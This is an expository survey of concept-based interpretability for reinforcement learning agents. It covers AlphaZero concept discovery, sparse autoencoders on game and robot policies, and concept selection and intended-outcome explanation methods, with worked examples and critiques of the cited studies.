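Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They wanted concepts that explain a plan lasting several moves, so they used AlphaZero's search as well as its network. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

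For a given position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and many inferior ones. The researchers run the positions along both kinds of line through the network and record the activations at one layer. Let z⁺ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ those after t moves of an inferior one. The concept vector v is the solution of

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ \ge\ v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

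The conditions require the concept to be at least as strong on the preferred line as on the alternative after every move. Minimising the sum of absolute weights keeps the vector sparse, as the penalty on the AlphaZero probes did. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so in practice the difference in strength between the two lines must exceed a positive margin.

Suppose the layer has three activations and the margin is 1. Subtracting the inferior line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 1, −1) after one move and (2, −3, 1) after two moves. The smallest vector that meets both conditions is (0.5, 0, 0). It uses only the first activation, because each of the other two is higher on the preferred line at one of these points and lower at the other.

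When a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero values about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add inferior lines that branch off from later points in the preferred line, and these extra conditions make accidental solutions less likely.

Even so, many vectors can meet the conditions for a single position, because each layer has thousands of activations. A vector that only tracked how well the player is doing would probably meet most of these conditions, since AlphaZero prefers lines that lead to better positions. The method therefore depends heavily on how the researchers filter the candidate vectors.

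### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favours concepts that AlphaZero learned near the end of its training.

The next filter checks whether a candidate can be taught to another network. The researchers collect prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the candidate's conditions. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final one on fewer than 20% of these positions. It trains on some of the prototypes by matching the final network's move probabilities, and the researchers count how often the student and the final network choose the same move on the remaining prototypes. A second student trains on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

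For the remaining concepts, students learned new prototypes faster if they had trained on prototypes of the same concept. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps. However, these students also improved more on random positions than the control students did, so the prototypes may be unusually instructive whatever concept they share.

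To measure novelty, the researchers test how well they can rebuild the vector from activations in human games and from activations in AlphaZero's games:

$$N(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

Each u is a basis vector computed from one set of games, and k is the number of basis vectors used. A positive score means AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

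In layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers searched, the activations from AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions and those from human games span 7,857, which gave some reason to expect novel concepts. But a novelty score compares what appears in two collections of games and doesn't measure what people understand, so a plan that grandmasters know well but seldom get to play could also count as novel.

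### Four grandmasters before and after

To test whether people could learn the concepts, the researchers recruited four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The players then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random and never told the players what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

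| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The journal version lists a gain of 6 points for the fourth player. That fits the 44% in the preprint by Schut and colleagues, which is 7 of 16, but it does not fit 7 of 15.

Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. This error appears too small, because the value calculated from the counts is at least 0.32 if each concept is one independent observation. At 0.32, the average gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero. Among the individual players,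 only the first gained more than chance differences between two sets of puzzles would usually produce.

The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Some of the improvement could come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The researchers also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time, but they can't rule it out. A second group could have studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts, much like the control the researchers ran for the student networks.

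In the study, four elite players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its examples. This makes it plausible that people can learn from concepts found this way, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. The study doesn't establish that the players learned these particular concepts, or that weaker players would benefit.

### A concept that is hard to name

One grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on h7. In another puzzle for the same concept,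 a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king.

The researchers suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit many good chess moves. They concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common, and they try to narrow the concept's meaning by relating its vector to known concepts such as space and recapture. Explaining AlphaZero's move requires a name for the concept, although a player can learn from the examples without one.

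It's also unclear whether AlphaZero uses the discovered vectors. The preprint by Schut and colleagues includes a test that amplifies concepts inside the network, but the concepts tested were ones that people had labelled. Teaching a student with a vector's examples shows that the examples are useful, but they could be useful even if changing the vector had no effect on AlphaZero's play.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

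Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for many features at once, without contrasting lines of play. They train these small networks on an agent's recorded activations and leave the agent unchanged. Agents probably track more properties than a layer has activations, so each activation helps represent several properties. To separate these properties, the autoencoder has more features than the layer has activations, but uses only a few at a time.

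The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of feature values f, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\, u_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely off. Each feature has its own direction u, which has length 1. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on active features:

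$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)$$

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly with values of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, for a total of 7, or with a value of 5 on the third alone. The penalty favours using the third direction because the total is smaller. If the agent's activations often lie along that direction, it may correspond to one property of the situation.

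The loss does not refer to a person's concepts or to the agent's actions. In DoorKey, one feature might be active whenever the agent stands at the locked door with the key in hand. A person could name it "holds the key", "the door can be opened" or "toggles next", and all three names would fit every recorded example. To choose between them, a researcher could place the agent in an empty corridor while it holds the key, so that only "holds the key" is true. That would test the name, but not whether the agent uses the feature.

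### Features of an agent that guesses a rule

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules by sorting nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which shape belongs in which bucket, and the two rules assign every shape to different buckets. The agent's only feedback is whether the game accepts each move. It learns to try a move that fits one rule and to switch to the other rule if the game rejects that move.

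The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations at each decision, then looked for features that were active almost only when the agent chose a particular shape or bucket. At least one feature with 80% precision or higher was active in every decision that used the matching bucket, and in 78.5% of decisions that used the matching shape.

These figures are less impressive than they look. When at least one of a bucket's selected features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time on average, because the features were wrong in different situations. The labels also describe the agent's own choice, and the researchers had added a loss term that rewarded the autoencoder for predicting the agent's action scores, so one would expect features that track the chosen bucket.

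One feature was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as they should if the agent was guessing between two rules. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the agent trying out a rule. But the description "puts a circle in bucket 1 early on" would fit equally well, and they didn't switch any feature off to see whether the agent would stop trying that rule.

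### Robot features that go with failure

Several studies in 2026 applied sparse autoencoders to vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These policies learn largely by imitating demonstrations, so they aren't strictly reinforcement learning agents. But like reinforcement learning agents, they make long sequences of decisions in which an early mistake can ruin the attempt.

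Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by one such policy, OpenVLA, at ten simulated household tasks. About half succeeded. The researchers estimated when each failure became unavoidable, which they call the point of no return, by letting the policy continue several times from saved moments in the attempt.

A simple classifier on the autoencoder's features could distinguish failures from successes before this point with an AUROC of 0.71. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. With the original activations, the AUROC was 0.65, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. With a strict threshold, the classifier raised an alarm in time for 33% of the failures and gave a false alarm in 14% of the successes. With a looser threshold, it caught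 88% of the failures in time but gave a false alarm in 64% of the successes.

Differences in difficulty between tasks may explain part of this result. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of its attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% of its attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a classifier that just recognised the moka pots would beat chance. The features also came from the earliest layer available and were averaged over the image, so they may describe the scene more than anything the policy has computed about its chances of success.

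Of the 30 attempts with the highest values of feature 480, 29 failed. These failures came from four tasks, so the feature doesn't simply mark one hard task. In the recordings, Rogers and colleagues saw the robot almost motionless near the object it was supposed to move.

They also had a vision-language model describe the features, then tested whether each description predicted its feature's activity in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions shuffled among the features. Individual scores varied widely. One description, of an open gripper approaching a moka pot, sounds as plausible as the others but scored 0.42, worse than chance. Another scored 0.89, but shuffled descriptions scored almost as high.

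None of this shows that the features cause failures. A feature may activate when a robot is stuck next to a pot without affecting the robot's movements.

### Forcing a feature on while the robot moves

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tested both the names of their features and some of the features' effects. They fixed a list of possible names beforehand, some describing the state, such as "the gripper is near the bowl", and others describing a decision, such as "the gripper closes next". They named a feature only if the name was true nearly every time the feature was active, and then checked the name on new episodes.

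In OpenVLA, fixing a feature at a high value while the robot was running increased the share of steps in the named direction from 0–25% to 92–100% for 12 of 14 motion concepts. Changing random features by the same amount did not steer the arm. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that a discovered feature affects behaviour in the way its name describes, but it doesn't show how much the policy relies on the feature at its usual values.

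If the gripper closes too early and misses a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too soon. If the feature for "closes next" is active and the one for "near the bowl" is not, the method's explanation is that the policy decided to close too soon.

This diagnosis depends partly on a feature being inactive, which is weaker evidence than a feature being active. Suppose "near the bowl" is true in 1,000 recorded cases, and its feature is active in 200, 190 of them correctly. The name is right 95% of the time when the feature is active, but the feature misses 81% of the cases where the gripper is near the bowl, so its inactivity would be little evidence that the gripper is elsewhere. The test that forces a feature on also covers only decisions, so the names for states are supported only by correlation.

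Researchers still disagree about how to train the autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues found most features in these policies respond to a narrow set of episodes or scenes, with at most one in ten general enough to count as broadly meaningful. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to averaging activations over a whole frame, so they encode each part of the input separately instead. Rogers and colleagues also averaged over the image, so the same objection applies to their features.

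Naming discovered features from a fixed list makes the names testable, but people still supply the list, which brings back some of the limits of supplied concepts. A feature that tracks something not on the list either gets no name or gets the name of a listed concept that happens to occur alongside it.

The effects of switching features off can be harder to interpret than those of forcing them on. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) sets selected features to zero during complete runs and compares the drop in success with the drop from zeroing randomly chosen features. The researchers interpret one set of results as broad sensitivity, not as evidence that particular features control particular events. If a robot fails after losing a feature, it depended on that feature, but the failure doesn't confirm that the feature represents the concept it was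 named for.

### Grouping Go positions into 64 concepts

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, sorts whole states into groups instead of splitting each state into features. The method takes a trained agent, records its activations during play and sorts them into K clusters, each with a centre μ. Every new observation o then belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre:

$$c = \arg\min_k \lVert f(o) - \mu_k \rVert$$

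Here f is the part of the agent that processes the observation. Pravetz then trains a new policy that receives only the cluster's number. For Go on a 7×7 board he used 64 clusters, so the new policy's only input when choosing a move is one of 64 numbers.

To test whether these concepts affect the action, he replaced the cluster number in each of 500 states with five alternatives in turn. The action changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. He concludes that the concepts drive the agent's behaviour, but he tested the new policy, whose only information about the board is the cluster number, so changing that number was bound to change many of its actions. To learn whether the original agent uses the same clusters, he would have to edit that agent's activations.

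Pravetz tested how much individual concepts matter by replacing the policy's move with a random legal one whenever a chosen concept was active. The policy normally won every game against GnuGo, an open-source Go program. Randomising moves in the 33.0% of states where concept 47 was active lowered the win rate to 90.6%, while doing the same in the 15.4% where concept 16 was active lowered it to 51.8%. How often a concept occurs is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters. Similarly, a DoorKey agent spends most of its time walking but can't reach the goal without the one step that opens the door.

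The win rates are weaker evidence about strategy than they appear to be. In another of his experiments, a policy that gave the same output for every position won 97.2% of its games against GnuGo. Since such simple play can win in this setting, concept 16 may matter because it triggers one effective move rather than because it represents an important idea about Go.

Before "Concept 16" could explain anything, someone would also have to examine its positions, suggest what they have in common and test that suggestion on new ones. The same cluster might not appear in another run, because the clusters depend on the grouping method's random starting point. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with other starting points, the groupings agreed only weakly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.21, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A second measure, which gives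 less weight to disagreements about states near the border between clusters, gave 0.59.

The same method failed on Breakout, where the new policies played no better than random agents. Pravetz attributes this to Go having naturally discrete states. This explanation is plausible because a policy with 64 possible inputs can't follow a ball precisely, but two games are not enough to establish where the method works.

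### Unnamed concepts shared by a team

In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) build discovered concepts into cooperating agents that each see only part of the environment. They tested the design on a food-collecting task and StarCraft battles, and report that it performs competitively with other methods.

Each agent summarises what it has seen and done so far, and turns the summary into a fixed number of concept slots. A slot has one vector for "present" and another for "absent". The network estimates a probability p that the concept is present and mixes the two:

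$$c_k = p_k\, c_k^+ + (1 - p_k)\, c_k^-$$

A second network combines the concepts of all the agents into a shared context, and learns to reconstruct the full state of the game from it. The context determines two weights for each concept. One, α, measures how relevant the concept is to the overall situation, and the other, β, how relevant it is in combination with the teammates' concepts. The value of an action u is then

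$$Q(u) = w_u^\top \sum_k (\alpha_k + \beta_k)\, c_k + b_u$$

The agent learns the concepts in its concept layer without people supplying them. Training requires the concepts to retain enough information to reconstruct what the agent observes, and rewards the agent for reaching situations where its next concepts are hard to predict. These requirements keep the concept slots informative, but they don't give any slot a meaning that a person would recognise. A slot with p = 0.9 is confidently "present", but p doesn't identify what is present. A slot could also carry several properties at once, because it holds a whole vector and has to help reconstruct the observation.

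Sun and colleagues present the weights as a measure of each concept's importance, but this can be misleading. Suppose one slot has a total weight of 0.6 and another 0.2, and their vectors contribute 0.1 and 1.5 to the value of an action before weighting. The weighted contributions are 0.06 and 0.30, so the slot with the smaller weight contributes five times as much. Because the last step is linear, researchers can calculate these contributions exactly for any decision.

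Researchers could find out what a slot stands for by setting its p to 0 and then to 1 in the same situation, and checking whether the agent's choice changes as they would expect from the proposed name. Because the teammates' weights depend on the shared context, the same edit could also change what the other agents do.

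## Where concept explanations fall short over a sequence of decisions

Whether people supply the concepts or find them in the agent's network, someone has to decide which ones an explanation needs. A concept is useful for a classifier if it helps predict the label, but for an agent it may make a difference only many steps later. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the door's location in MiniGrid is useful only if the agent can first get the key.

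### Concepts as groups of states

Raman and colleagues call a concept decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. They treat a list of yes-or-no concepts as a way to sort states into groups. All states with the same concept values belong to one group, and a policy that receives only the concepts has to act the same way in all of them. This does no harm if the states in each group are interchangeable. The Q-distance measures how far two states are from that, by taking the largest difference between their action values:

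$$D(s,s') = \max_a \big|Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\big|$$

The abstraction error ε of a list of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states in the same group:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{s,s'\,:\;g(s)=g(s')} D(s,s')$$

If ε is zero for the action values of the best possible policy, the concepts contain everything an agent needs to play optimally. If ε is above zero, a result that David Abel and colleagues proved in 2016 limits the damage:

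$$V^{*}(s) - V^{c}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here V* is the value of a state under the best policy, and Vᶜ is its value under the best policy that receives only the concepts.

### A loop of four states

Raman and colleagues illustrate the idea with four states in a loop. In each state, the agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns 1 for every step that begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing in state 2 or 4. If γ is 0.9, staying in state 1 or 3 forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10.

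Suppose the agent may use only one concept. If the concept is "the state's number is even", the agent can stay in the odd states and move in the even ones, which is optimal. The concept "the number is a multiple of three" separates only state 3 from the rest, so the best policy stays in state 3 and moves right everywhere else. State 2 is one step from state 3, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. From state 1 the agent earns 1 and moves to state 2, so the value is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. From state 4 it moves to state 1, so the value is 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19.

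| Starting state | Concept: even | Concept: multiple of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 |

The second policy mistakenly leaves state 1 instead of staying there, but it loses little reward because a rewarding state is always nearby.

The bound is too loose to show this. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so ε is 1.9 for the multiple-of-three concept, and the bound allows a loss of 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380. The largest actual loss is 0.9, and no policy in this loop could lose more than 10. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is below the largest possible loss only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99. Many agents are trained with γ = 0.99, so their concepts would have to be almost perfect for the bound to guarantee anything.

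### How the algorithm selects concepts

The decision-relevant selection (DRS) algorithm starts from a trained policy, a bank of candidate concepts and a limit on how many to keep. It runs the policy, records the states that come up, and estimates their action values with a separate network. It then computes the Q-distance for every pair of states. An optimiser picks the concepts that minimise the total Q-distance between states in the same group while separating at least a set share, ρ, of the pairs in which the trained policy takes different actions.

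The requirement about actions matters because two states can have a large Q-distance and still call for the same action. In DoorKey, an agent in the corridor should move forward whether it is one step from the goal or ten. With a final reward of 0.93 and a γ of 0.99, moving forward is worth 0.93 in the nearer state and 0.85 in the other, a difference of 0.08. Two states at a junction may differ by only about 0.02, the value lost by a wrong turn at the locked door, even if the agent should turn left in one and right in the other. An algorithm that used only Q-distance would separate the two corridor states before the two junction states, although a person explaining the agent's choice would care about the junction.

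Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the list with the smallest possible ε for its length. The proof assumes that ρ is zero and that a pair of states counts as separated only if the concepts also separate every pair with a larger Q-distance.

Without this constraint, the algorithm can choose a list with a larger ε. Suppose there is room for one more concept, and three pairs of states still share a group, with Q-distances of 5, 3 and 3. Concept A separates only the first pair, and concept B separates the other two. Choosing A leaves a total Q-distance of 6, and choosing B leaves 5, so the algorithm picks B. But B leaves an ε of 5, whereas A would have reduced it to 3. With the constraint, separating the two pairs with smaller Q-distances doesn't count in B's favor, and the algorithm picks A.

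In their experiments, the researchers dropped this constraint, which they say is too strict in practice, and set ρ to 0.75, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm they ran. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, restoring the constraint made the results worse, and so did setting ρ to zero. The bound on lost value still applies to any list of concepts, but using it requires the true ε over all states, and the experiments had only estimated values and a sample of states. Another of their theorems allows for errors in the estimates, though it also assumes the constraint they dropped. If every value is off by at most δ, ε rises by at most 4δ. With γ = 0.9, a δ of only 0.01 adds 8 to the bound, when the maximum value is 10. DRS as they ran it is a sensible heuristic supported by the experiments rather than by the proof.

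### Results in five environments

The researchers used each method to select a quarter of the candidate concepts, then trained a new policy on the selected concepts. They compared DRS with random selection, with choosing the concepts whose values vary most, and with a greedy method that chooses concepts by how well each accounts for differences in action values. One set of experiments used true concept values, and another used values that a network predicted from images. The experiments with predicted values also included DRS-log, a variant that takes prediction errors into account.

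| Environment | True concept values | Predicted concept values |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | DRS 159% above the best alternative | At least 58% above |
| MiniGrid | 28% above | At or near the top |
| Boxing | 5% above | At or near the top |
| Glucose control | 44% above | Not run separately |
| Pong | Poor | At or near the top |

In MiniGrid, DRS consistently selected concepts for the direction the agent faces, which the greedy and variance methods left out. These concepts fit the definition of decision-relevance well, because whether the agent should turn or go forward depends on which way it faces.

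The percentages are hard to compare because they refer to rewards that the researchers rescaled to a range from 0 to 100. In the glucose task, the researchers set the ends of the range after seeing how the policies performed. A different zero point would change the 44%.

Pong is the exception, since DRS did poorly with true concept values and well with predicted ones. Raman and colleagues suggest that the concepts DRS chose allow better use of uncertainty. Another possibility is leakage, because the policy received the predictors' raw scores instead of rounded yes-or-no values. Rounding the predicted values before they reach the policy would test this.

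The researchers also report that DRS matches hand-picked concept lists. They tested this only on bird photographs, where DRS chose the same 112 of 312 concepts that most earlier studies use. The variance method chose the same 112, so the match isn't evidence for decision-relevance in particular.

Like a distilled copy, DRS depends on which states the trained policy visits. If that policy never reaches the locked door without the key, "holds the key" separates no pair of states at the door, although a new policy that makes more mistakes may well need it. In MiniGrid, however, DRS still chose concepts that led to optimal performance when it started from a policy with only 100,000 steps of training, while the greedy and variance methods did at least 18% worse. A less trained policy may even help, because it visits more kinds of states.

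### What a single frame leaves out

Even a well-chosen concept is of little use if its value can't be determined from the agent's input. In CartPole, a single image of a pole leaning slightly to the right doesn't show whether the pole is falling further or swinging back, and the two cases can call for opposite pushes. If the two cases are equally common, a predictor given only that image can't be right about the direction more than half the time. Raman and colleagues' predictors were at least 95% accurate for position and angle, but only 85% accurate for the velocity concepts. For Pong, they compute the ball's velocity from the last two frames, an easy fix when the missing information is only one step old.

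An agent's decision often depends on something it saw earlier. In DoorKey, where the default view is 7×7 tiles, an agent may see the key, turn away and come back for it later. While the key is out of view, the concept "the key is in the corner behind the agent" is still true, and a simulator can supply the label. An agent with memory could act on this concept, but a concept predictor without memory could not predict it from the current view.

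*CDE* (2025), a method that uses concepts to train robots, has the same problem. The robot's camera is on its wrist and often misses the object the robot is supposed to handle. The method therefore gives each concept one representation for "present" and another for "absent", and switches between them according to how many pixels the object covers. This is practical for control but would mislead as an explanation, because a mug that slips out of the picture becomes "absent" while it is still on the table. A person would probably read "absent" as a description of the room rather than of the camera's view.

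Balloch instead connects the concept layer to the world model's memory as well as to the current image. The layer was highly accurate on robot tasks, even though the arm or other objects sometimes hid an object completely. But most of these concepts were about which objects are in the scene, and that rarely changes during a task. Remembering that there is a bowl is much easier than remembering how many times the robot has already tried to pick it up. Balloch also considers a complete list of concepts unrealistic in reinforcement learning, and adds a residual channel.

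### Errors that combine and errors that persist

Even when each concept is usually right, the full description can often contain an error. If each of DoorKey's twelve concepts is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all twelve are right in only 54% of states (0.95¹²), so a person who reads the full list at every step would see at least one false value almost half the time.

This error rate barely affected the performance of Ye and colleagues' DoorKey agent, probably because most concept values don't matter at most steps. Errors do more harm in other tasks. In Raman and colleagues' CartPole experiments, predictors with 85% accuracy limited the reward to 43 out of 100, whereas 95% accuracy and three concepts gave 77. In MiniGrid, 95% accuracy was enough for a reward of 93, but it was not enough for good performance in Pong or the glucose task.

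Averages also hide where the errors fall. Raman and colleagues prove that errors in very few states can make ε as large as it can possibly be, even if the predictors are right everywhere else. The argument is short. Take the two states with the largest Q-distance and, in one of them, flip every concept on which they differ. The two states now have identical descriptions. This is a worst case, and DRS-log assumes a milder one in which errors strike at random. If a concept differs between two states and its predictor is right with probability δ, the predicted values still differ with probability

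$$\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2$$

because either both predictions are right or both are wrong. For an accuracy of 95% this is about 0.91, and for 85% it is about 0.75. Two independent concepts with 85% accuracy separate the states with probability 1 − 0.255², or 0.93, so some redundancy in the list can make up for unreliable predictors.

The assumption that errors are independent is hard to defend over a sequence of decisions. Suppose a DoorKey agent stands in front of the locked door and the concept predictor returns "door open". The agent tries to walk forward, but the door blocks it, so the next frame is identical. A predictor without randomness or memory returns the same wrong value for the same frame, and if the policy also has no randomness, the agent keeps trying to walk forward until the episode ends. If the predictor had got the second frame right, the agent would have toggled the door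 and lost only one step out of 250.

Let this happen in 5% of episodes, for instance because the predictor has trouble with one colour of door. The average reward falls by 5%, from 0.928 to 0.882, which may not worry anyone. The effect on the concept's accuracy is much larger. On recordings of an expert who opens every door at once, an episode has 20 steps and only one of them is in front of the locked door, so "door open" is wrong in 1 frame out of 400. When the agent itself plays, the bad episodes last for all 250 steps, and it spends 235 of them at the door. The concept is then wrong in

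$$\frac{0.05 \times 235}{0.95 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 250} = 37\%$$

of all frames. The predictor is exactly the same in both cases. The agent's own actions have filled the data with the one situation that the predictor gets wrong.

A person watching the concept values can easily catch this kind of error, since the values keep showing an open door that the agent can't walk through. Correcting the value once would get the agent unstuck. This is the best case for a concept layer, and a test that corrects random concepts at random moments would understate the benefit. Raman and colleagues ran such a test with deliberately undertrained agents, correcting a random half of the concepts. DRS had the highest reward afterwards in all four environments, leading by 87% in MiniGrid and 0.5% in Boxing. These leads are over other methods for selecting concepts, and DRS was also ahead before any correction.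 In CartPole, correcting half the concepts raised the DRS agent's reward by only 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%.

### The same description and two different futures

A list of concept values can be complete and correct and still leave out what a user wants to know, such as where the agent is heading. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. As long as both lie in the same direction, the agent's current state and action are the same whichever one it eventually reaches, so the explanation "It moves up because the way up is free" is true in both cases.

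One response is to compare what would happen under the agent's policy with what would happen under an alternative the user has in mind. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method of this kind that Jasper van der Waa and colleagues published in 2018. It translates states into hand-made concepts such as "in a trap" or "near the forest", simulates both policies for a set number of steps, and reports which concepts come up on only one of the two paths. A user who asks "why not go left?" therefore gets an answer in terms of consequences they can understand. But Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues object in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) that the method considers only the most likely path. It also needs a full model of the environment.

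The simulated path also shows what would happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. For example, a Blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed set of games may have seen an unusual number of players go bust, and so learned to stick too early. A simulation with a fair deck shows that taking another card would have been fine, which makes the agent's choice look senseless even though the losses in its training data would explain it.

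### Can a value function reveal an intended outcome?

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) seek explanations of this second kind. They want to know which future states contributed to the agent's estimate of an action's value in a given state. They argue that nobody can recover this information from a trained agent.

Yau and colleagues conclude that a post-hoc explanation of intended outcomes is impossible whenever an environment has several optimal policies. Their proof uses a small example without discounting, in which the agent moves up or down twice. Going the same way both times earns 2, and changing direction earns 1. Both first moves are therefore worth 2, and there are two optimal policies. Someone who knows only that the start is worth 2 can't tell whether the agent will go up twice or down twice.

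The example shows that a single value doesn't identify a path, but the conclusion is broader than that. Anyone who has the full table of action values and knows how the moves work can follow the agent's path. After going up, the table gives 2 for going up again and 1 for going down, so the next move is clear. Only the choice between the two first moves remains open, and watching the agent shows which one it takes.

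A better argument for this point doesn't need two optimal policies. Suppose a win in Blackjack earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the agent's value for taking another card is 0. The agent could have learned this value from games that it won and lost equally often, or from games that always ended in a draw. Simulating more games can't show which, because simulation measures the real deck and not the games the agent learned from. If the agent consists only of a table of values, that information is lost.

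### Recording outcomes during training

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to keep a record while the agent learns. Alongside each action value, they store a "belief map" H, which holds the discounted number of future visits to every state and action. Whenever Q-learning updates a value, the same step updates the map:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big)$$

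The rule has the same form as Q-learning, except that the reward is replaced by 𝟏, a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Here a* is the action with the highest value in the next state s′. In the small example, the finished map for going up has a 1 for each of the two upward moves, and the map for going down has a 1 for each of the two downward moves. Multiplying either map by the rewards gives 0 + 2 = 2, so the two actions have the same value even though their maps show different future moves.

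Yau and colleagues prove that, for an agent that stores its action values in a table, multiplying the map by the rewards reproduces the action value after every update. The proof requires that the table and the map both start at zero and that the state and action determine the reward. It fails for deep networks because they start from random weights. For a deep agent, a separate network learns the map from the same experience, and in the pole-balancing task this network was larger than the agent's own. Nothing forces the map to agree with the agent's values, and the researchers acknowledge that it could attribute the wrong intention to a deep agent.

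The maps did explain some behaviour that simulation alone would not. In Blackjack, the map of a badly trained agent showed too high a chance of going bust, which explains its caution. In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good routes. But the terms "belief" and "intention" overstate what these maps are, because a map is a weighted record of past experience that the agent doesn't consult when it acts.

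### What networks with plans change

Yau and colleagues say they do not try to understand the agent's internal computations. Their result therefore leaves open what a researcher could find in a network's activations, which can contain much more than the final values. The Sokoban agents are the clearest example, because researchers decoded planned box movements after training and redirected the agents by editing those plans. Those agents also learned a policy directly, so the proof, which assumes a value-based agent, does not cover them.

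Sokoban plans also appear in more ordinary networks. Bush and colleagues trained an agent with 24 residual blocks, a standard architecture from image recognition, which has no memory and makes a single pass through its layers. Probes could decode where the agent would push the boxes, and their accuracy rose until about the tenth layer. In two of the four levels the researchers drew, the plan at that layer would have solved the puzzle. Editing the plan redirected the agent, but the researchers had to multiply the probe's direction by four. The edits worked best at the first layer, although the probes were less accurate there than in later layers. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and guess that the network forms a plan in its early layers and refines it in later ones.

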